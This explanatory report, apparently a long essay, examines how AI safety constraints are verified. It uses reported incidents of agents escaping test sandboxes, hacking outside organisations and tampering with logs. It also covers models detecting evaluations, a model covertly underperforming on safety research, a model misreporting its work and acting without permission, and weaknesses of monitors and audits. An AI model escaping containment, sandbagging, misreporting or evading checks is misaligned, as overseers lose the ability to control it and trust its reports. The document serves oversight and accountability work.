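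An outside company, Irregular, had provided the test environment. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and reports that neither knew about the error until the review. If each company thought the other had closed the connection, neither checked that it was closed.

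The earliest of these incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. The two victims that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed either. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully validating every route to the internet beforehand, or monitoring the tests live, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Finding it afterwards was much harder, because only six of the 141,006 runs were bad. Someone reading transcripts at random would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance of finding even one.

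The review also missed a case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search, which relied on an AI agent, overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. This scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding all four is encouraging, but with so few known cases, the scan could still be missing about half of such incidents at 95% confidence.

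The OpenAI and Anthropic failures call for different checks. Someone could probably have exposed Anthropic's error by trying to open an outside website from the test machine. OpenAI's environment might well have passed that check, because its agents had to exploit flaws that nobody knew about. To verify that an environment can contain a capable model, a developer needs an attacker at least as good as the model. But the developer doesn't know how good the model is before testing it, and the model may be the best attacker the developer has.

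Isolation is only one possible constraint. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions in a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which had deliberately given it internet access. The safety of that test depended on the model staying within its instructions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. These cases show that the problem is not confined to one company, but not how often it occurs.

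### California's complaint

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state makes these allegations "based on information and belief", meaning it believes them but has yet to prove them, and no court has ruled on them.

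The complaint contrasts the figure of 80 with the 27 incidents that OpenAI had made public by then. If both numbers are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had disclosed only about a third of them. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* points out that the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. Calculating a failure rate from it would require a definition of losing control and the number of tests. The figure also isn't comparable with Anthropic's four incidents, which were all break-ins at other organisations.

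Bonta further alleges that an agent escaped again on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. OpenAI allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but nothing stopped the training run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until human reviewers intervened. An alarm limits harm only if a person or an automatic system acts on it in time. OpenAI's responders had also traced the 27 June alert to the right test but let the test continue.

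OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have both reported that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. OpenAI also said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That other laboratories had the same problem is a reasonable objection to being the only defendant, but it doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI broke its own policies. To judge that allegation, a court would have to compare the policies' wording with the records of what staff knew and decided.

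Those records are also in dispute. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena in September and that, according to his office, the company has not answered the office's detailed questions. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. If the case goes ahead, it could produce the kind of evidence the Challenger commission had, including who received each warning and who allowed testing to continue.

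### Evaluation awareness

In Anthropic's incidents, the models mostly mistakenly treated the real world as a test. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be wrong, but then concluded that it was in a simulation. Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as real and continued, while a newer research model did the same and stopped. Anthropic thinks the newer models may be better behaved, but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

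Researchers more often worry about the opposite case, called evaluation awareness, in which a model detects that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. A language model can detect a test without anyone intending it to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to recognise the emissions test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists as clues inconsistent replies from simulated tools, artificial data and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular response.

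There are several ways to measure it:

- Researchers can read the model's written reasoning and count how often it mentions a test. This misses any awareness the model does not write down.
- They can ask the model to sort transcripts into tests and real use. Accuracy near 50% on an even mix suggests it can't tell them apart, at least when asked.
- They can examine the model's internal activity for signs that it is treating the situation as a test. This can reveal unwritten awareness, but somebody has to interpret the signals.

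These methods measure how common awareness is. To find out whether awareness affects a model's behaviour, researchers also have to change what the model believes about the situation and see whether it acts differently.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. The models did so much less often afterwards, but their reasoning frequently mentioned that they might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from the models recognising the tests, and the low rate might not have carried over to ordinary work.

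Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the other direction among newer models. They tested whether six models respected a warning that appeared during a task, and compared the results with the same models' behaviour in comparable real situations. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

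The models' guesses about the test's purpose may explain the gap. Attackers sometimes hide instructions in a file or web page to hijack an agent that reads it, and developers test whether agents ignore them. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted instruction may ignore it to pass the test. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting planted instructions.

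Those two figures could differ because one set of cases was harder, so Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but naming the right purpose raised its success substantially and naming the wrong one lowered it. This is good evidence that beliefs about the purpose affect behaviour. The size of the gap between tests and real use is less certain, because the researchers could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

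Anthropic has looked inside its models for awareness of being tested. The LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method used in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator examines the model's internal activity during each simulated conversation, and a judge model scores the conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

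cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The objection is important because the two possibilities would call for opposite corrections. If Mythos 5.2 behaves better when it suspects a test, its real conduct is worse than the audit suggests. If it behaves like the OpenAI models, its real conduct may be better.

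Outside reviewers have not settled this. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, but its reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could veto publication or redact the text, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The reviewers could judge whether the argument followed from the evidence presented, but they could not repeat the tests behind it.

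### Tests that measure the wrong thing

A test can also mislead when the model has not detected that it is being tested. Anthropic wrote in a paper on weaknesses in safety evaluations, published on 13 November 2026, that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*).

Many tests give the model a single harmful request and record whether it refuses, but people who want harmful help often ask for it gradually. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes Anthropic's example of a user who plans a romance scam but claims to be helping a widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless by itself. Anthropic recommends simulating whole conversations and failing the model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

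Scoring whole conversations instead of single answers can give a much higher failure rate, even without gradual persuasion. Suppose a model gives in to 2% of harmful requests, and a user makes five in a conversation. If the answers are independent, the model will give in at least once in about 10% of such conversations. Its developer could accurately report either that it refused 98% of harmful requests or that it never gave in during about 90% of conversations.

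Requiring a model to refuse can also be an inadequate safety constraint, even if the model always meets it. A model that refused every question about suicide would score perfectly on a refusal test but fail a user who needed help. Anthropic therefore wants developers to count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers.

Grading can introduce more errors. Developers increasingly use AI models to grade test conversations because there are too many for people to read. A grading model may pass an answer that contains harmful information because the answer also includes a warning. Some favour longer answers, or answers from models made by the same company. Anthropic recommends checking their grades against those of human experts. It also warns that results can depend on details such as whether questions are multiple-choice, and that a tested model may do well because the questions were in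 its training data.

### What a passed test still supports

Evaluation awareness makes a model's failures on ability tests less reliable evidence than its successes. A model that breaks into a computer during a test has at least that much skill, whatever it believed about the situation. If it fails, it may lack the skill or may be holding back, which researchers call sandbagging, so the failure is weak evidence of the limit of its abilities. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic wrote in its 2026 risk report that a model could underperform on tests of dangerous abilities in order to be deployed or to face less monitoring.

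OpenAI found related underperformance when its researchers gave GPT-6 Astra matched programming tasks, some described as safety research and others as capabilities work. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the tasks described as safety research and 16% on the others, according to OpenAI's account, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. In most of the work sessions where staff had first noticed the problem, the model's reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag it. One researcher, Marcus Williams, said there was no evidence of a strategy and suggested that the model treated the tasks as suspect but avoided refusing openly. An evaluator who saw only the lower score would still have underestimated what Astra could do.

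Bad behaviour in a test is harder to interpret than a demonstrated skill. It shows that the model can behave that way, but the test may overstate how often it would do so in real use if the model thought nothing was real or misread the purpose, as in the study of warnings. Good behaviour in a test can make a model look safer than it is. According to a post published by Redwood Research, a passed assessment should increase confidence only if the assessment reliably detects misaligned models, those with aims their developers did not intend. This requires that the model cannot evade detection and that training has not hidden the bad behaviour without removing it. A developer that trains a model until it passes a particular test can therefore make that test less informative.

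An audit can still provide useful evidence when the rate of test awareness is high. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 simulated conversations and finds no serious misconduct. At 95% confidence, this rules out misconduct rates above 0.3% in conditions like the test. If awareness affected 43% of the conversations and the developer discards them, the other 570 still rule out rates above about 0.5%. The larger risk is that the remaining conversations are unrepresentative. Scenarios that give a model a chance to commit serious misconduct may look the most contrived, so the developer could discard most of the conversations that test for it.

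Comparisons between models may be more reliable than the scores themselves. OpenAI reports that models that did better on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use, although every model's test score was too low. This ranking is tentative because it covers only six models. A developer could use such a test to notice that a new version is worse than the last, but not to promise customers a particular failure rate.

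Monitoring real use avoids some of the artificial clues that a model is being tested, but OpenAI notes that monitors can miss misconduct, rare failures may take a long time to appear, and safeguards that block an action also hide what the model would have done next. OpenAI can also replay anonymised real conversations with a new model, but if the task requires tools, another model has to simulate the tools' outputs, and mistakes in the simulation can reveal the test.

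A test that worked for one model may also fail for its successor. OpenAI warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. The false-pass rate could therefore rise even if the questions and pass mark stay the same, so a developer has to verify the test again for each new model before relying on a pass.

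## Ways to verify safety constraints on AI systems

An outsider can learn little from a passed test unless somebody can check how the company ran it and what it did with the result. The main proposals for checking this are compliance reviews, safety cases, stage reviews and outside assessors who work inside the company. AI companies have promised or begun to use all four, mostly since the Hugging Face attack, so there is little evidence yet of how well any of them works.

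### Compliance reviews

Homewood and colleagues list who could review a company's compliance with its own safety framework, including the big accounting firms, law firms, security auditors and organisations that evaluate models, such as METR. Accountants know how to examine records but may not be able to tell whether a test of a model's hacking ability was any good, so for a more ambitious review they suggest pairing an accounting firm with an evaluation firm.

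The reviewer then needs information about the company's governance and safeguards. Published policies and organisation charts show how the company intends to govern itself, and internal reports show how it carried out those plans. Staff interviews can reveal whether people follow the procedures, and access to code and monitoring systems lets the reviewer check the safeguards directly. The cheapest review in the paper uses just the policies and charts, so it could establish only what the company intended to do.

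To assess compliance, the reviewer can turn the framework into a list of controls, each of which is either in place or not. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, commits the company not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A reviewer might break that sentence down like this:

- Staff ran the capability tests on the version they released and finished before the release.
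- For each high-rated risk, a document written before the release names the safeguards that must be running.
- Somebody outside the team that built the safeguards tried to defeat them, and the results are on file.
- The Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that recommends safeguards, gave its recommendation before the release.

Each control needs a dated record, and a missing record counts as a failure. The second control might have prevented much of the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI would have had to write down beforehand whether the model needed safeguards against its own misbehaviour. But no control on the list can show that the company minimised the risks "sufficiently", because a compliance review does not assess adequacy.

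A company may not have to delay anything when a control fails. In the paper's minimal version, the company delays nothing and tells the public only that a review took place. In the most comprehensive version, it delays certain actions, but only until it complies in key areas. The two more demanding versions repeat the review every 12 months, which is slow for this industry. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra, so several models could come out between annual reviews. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that a new release or a serious incident should trigger a review. They also propose that each finding include the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true.

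The main weakness is that the reviewer depends on the company it reviews. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and an auditor could rule out significant deception only at level 4. They place the best current practice at level 1 and consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. A review today could therefore catch a forgotten test much more easily than a falsified result.

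Reviewers also have a financial reason to favour the company, which would normally choose and pay them. Pollution auditors in Gujarat reported far more honestly once the plants they audited could no longer choose or pay them. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

Giving reviewers more access makes them less dependent on the company but creates a security risk. Homewood and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a misconfiguration during a security review and later used it to access data from the bank Capital One. They suggest that reviewers read sensitive documents in a supervised room and that the company log every file they open.

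### Safety cases

A company can comply with its framework and still run a dangerous system. A safety case is an argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use. It starts with a claim, such as "no agent in this training run can reach the internet", and breaks it into smaller claims that would together make it true. These might be that the agents have only one route out of their sandbox and that this route carries only approved software. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as the network settings and the results of attempts to break out.

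Finally, someone who did not write the safety case tries to refute it. They might look for a second route out, or ask whether the attempts to break out used the current settings. A safety case for OpenAI's ExploitGym tests would have needed evidence that agents could not use the internal software service to reach the internet. Anyone who asked for that evidence before the tests might have found that the service was a weak point.

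On 28 September 2026, eight days after another agent allegedly escaped, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

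The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines. Several of them address things that had gone wrong that summer:

- Developers should attack the sandbox, and every service the model could touch, using versions of the model from the training run itself.
- A serious alert should reach a person on call and also pause the run automatically. California alleges that the run on 20 September continued for two hours after the alarm.
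- Developers should store records of what agents did where nobody can alter them. The Hugging Face agents had tried to tamper with logs.
- Developers should track how often models recognise that they are in a test, and set a level at which this blocks further progress.

These precautions are sensible, but they do not yet make a safety case, because a developer could follow every guideline without stating how likely an escape would still be or why that likelihood is acceptable. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so they do not apply once employees or customers start using the model.

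Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, makes the more basic criticism that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather have engineers search for ways the system could cause harm. The Nimrod safety case fits her description well, since the people who wrote it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. People writing a safety case for an AI company have an even stronger reason to find reassuring evidence if the company needs the document before it can restart an expensive training run.

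But a company without a safety case has the same bias, and its critics have no written argument to challenge. Much depends on whether the challenger has the time and authority to delay the run. The case should also record what the challenger tried and the best evidence against the claim. Without that record, the approver can't tell whether the challenger found nothing or never looked.

### Stage reviews

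A safety case can be written for each stage of a model's development, with a review to decide whether the model may move to the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes such a system. In the research stage, staff train and test a model in sealed environments. Employees then use it for practical work, and finally it becomes available outside the company. OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage and requires a safety review before the model moves on.

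The reviewers have to rely on different protections as the model moves from training to use by employees. During training, OpenAI does not yet know how well the model will behave, so it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. An employee's agent needs access to real files and tools, so its safety depends more on its own behaviour and on limits built into the surrounding software. A sandbox that passed the training review would therefore be poor evidence that the agent is safe for employees to use.

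OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, break out of their environment or contact agents they should be separated from. These models are capable attackers, but a model that holds back in other tests could also fail to find or report a way out here.

OpenAI had already shown that it could refuse to proceed. In August it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence about the model's behaviour from smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's explanation: in internal tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor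 about what it had and hadn't done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

The cancellation is good evidence that an internal review can stop a release, but it was a fairly easy case because customers don't want an agent that misreports its work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, treated it as a normal product decision, since the model would not have been good for users. A harder test would be a model that customers would love but that fails a safety review soon after a competitor released a better one.

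The obvious objection is that OpenAI is both applicant and approver. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject its advice. A board committee oversees the decision. The November post says the group "may" review decisions about moving between stages, which doesn't commit the company to asking for a review. At the Vogtle nuclear plant, by contrast, the regulator had to find that every criterion was met before the plant's operator could load fuel.

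In another proposal, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested applying something similar to the whole industry. Every company would have to prove that its safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. Common rules would keep cautious companies from losing ground to less careful ones. The criteria for crossing the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

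OpenAI favours measuring models against the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A company could therefore pass a threshold without anyone else being able to show that it had. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the rule.

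### Outside assessors inside the company

thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* recounts that in September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, the day California sued the company, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would take part. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI linked the programme to the independent assessments it had agreed to in the White House accord.

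| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, without pay |
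| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Assessors can test specific claims. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation of whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when employees use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. To check employees' use, Apollo has to look at internal records that outside testers rarely see.

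Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can read models' unedited reasoning and many records of earlier training and test runs. They can request more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can judge how much the refusals matter.

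OpenAI can also ask Transluce to redact confidential information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models used only inside the company. The board's safety committee will receive the full findings. The public will learn specifics about internal models, the kind mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, only if the committee or OpenAI discloses them.

Critics focus on whom the assessors can talk to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to speak to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, which carries NPR's report, also reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive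 conversation.

That restriction could remove one of the best reasons for bringing in outsiders. Homewood and colleagues note that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not raised with senior management. They are less likely to do so if OpenAI will hear about it first. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during work with outsiders, according to thezvi. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. The dismissals might make other staff more careful about what they tell an assessor.

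Even when employees talk, Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. This protects OpenAI against office rumours, but some published findings may rest on the company's own confirmation. Apollo would help readers by marking those findings.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI in many cases approves the assessors' staff. This is less troubling than the limits on conversations, at least for Transluce, whose agreement lists security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest as the grounds for screening, and a company has good reason to check who reads its source code. The magazine also notes that OpenAI acknowledged giving METR a narrower task than METR had proposed.

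OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. It also plans a second, broader assessment with Transluce in early 2027, which should cover how test results affect release decisions. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. A gradual start isn't what Altman promised, though it is defensible when outsiders are handling such valuable secrets.

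None of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi points out, and this is their most serious gap. An assessor might find that a model behaves well even though the company skipped a review that its framework requires. Detecting the skipped review would take a broader compliance review than any of these agreements provides for.

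### A hospital agent, from rule to signature

A complete approval is easier to understand when the constraint is simpler. Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to read patients' records and draft all 5,000 of the hospital's daily medication orders. The agent may draft orders but never place them.

The hospital first has to write the constraint so that a violation could be shown. It writes that no order may become active until a licensed prescriber has signed that particular order from a personal login, after the agent's last edit. One active order without such a signature is a violation. The ordering system logs every signature, and the agent can't edit the log. A constraint such as "Doctors remain in control of prescribing" would be too vague, because almost any arrangement could be said to satisfy it.

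The supplier offers to prove compliance by testing. It runs the agent on 2,995 simulated patients, and the agent never tries to place an order. By the formula for clean trials, this rules out only violation rates above 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. At 5,000 orders a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean five violations a day. To rule out more than one violation a year, the supplier would need about 5.5 million clean trials, the number of orders the hospital handles in three years. The agent might also behave differently with real patients.

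So the hospital removes the permission by giving the agent its own account, which can read records and save drafts but can't sign or activate anything. If the ordering system enforces this, the constraint no longer depends on the agent's intentions, just as the steel bolt on the lifting bridge holds the gates shut whatever the software does.

The hospital still has to verify on the live system that the permission is gone, because the supplier's test copy may have different settings. An engineer who did not set up the account logs in with the agent's credentials. She tries to place an order for a fictitious patient by every route the system offers, including the ordering screen, the interface for other software, bulk uploads and repeat prescriptions. The system rejects every attempt. She then places the same order from a prescriber's account, and it goes through, which rules out the possibility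 that the system rejects all orders for fictitious patients.

The hospital also asks a pharmacist to prove the claim wrong. He notices that once a doctor has signed a week's course of a drug, the system lets a renewal become active without a new signature. The engineer had tested new repeat prescriptions but not renewals of existing ones. The hospital switches off automatic renewal, and the engineer repeats all her tests because the change could have created another way to activate a prescription without a signature. She also confirms that the agent can't access a doctor's password or a session that a doctor has left open.

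The chief pharmacist, Helen Marsh, signs the approval. She does not report to the manager responsible for launching the agent, and she can refuse without anyone else's agreement. Her record names the version of the ordering system, who made each attempt, what happened, and what nobody checked. It also lists the changes that void the approval:

- the agent's account gains a permission, or the agent gets another account or a new tool
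- the hospital upgrades the ordering system or adds a way to place orders
- another hospital, or a ward with different settings, starts to use the agent
- an order becomes active without a prescriber's signature

After any of these changes, the agent stops drafting until somebody repeats the checks and Marsh signs again. Since staff may forget to report a change, a script also tries every night to place an order for the fictitious patient from the agent's account. If the order goes through, or no result arrives by morning, the system disables the account.

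A new version of the AI model is not on the list, because the permission doesn't depend on the model. But the constraint covers only who places an order, and a doctor can sign a dangerous draft. If one draft in 100 contains a dangerous dose and doctors miss one in 20 of those, two or three dangerous orders a day will reach the pharmacy with valid signatures. The hospital therefore needs a second constraint, on how many dangerous drafts doctors sign. It can test this by planting wrong doses in drafts for fictitious patients and counting how many of them the doctors catch. A new model version would void the approval for this second constraint, because the new model might make mistakes that doctors find harder to spot.
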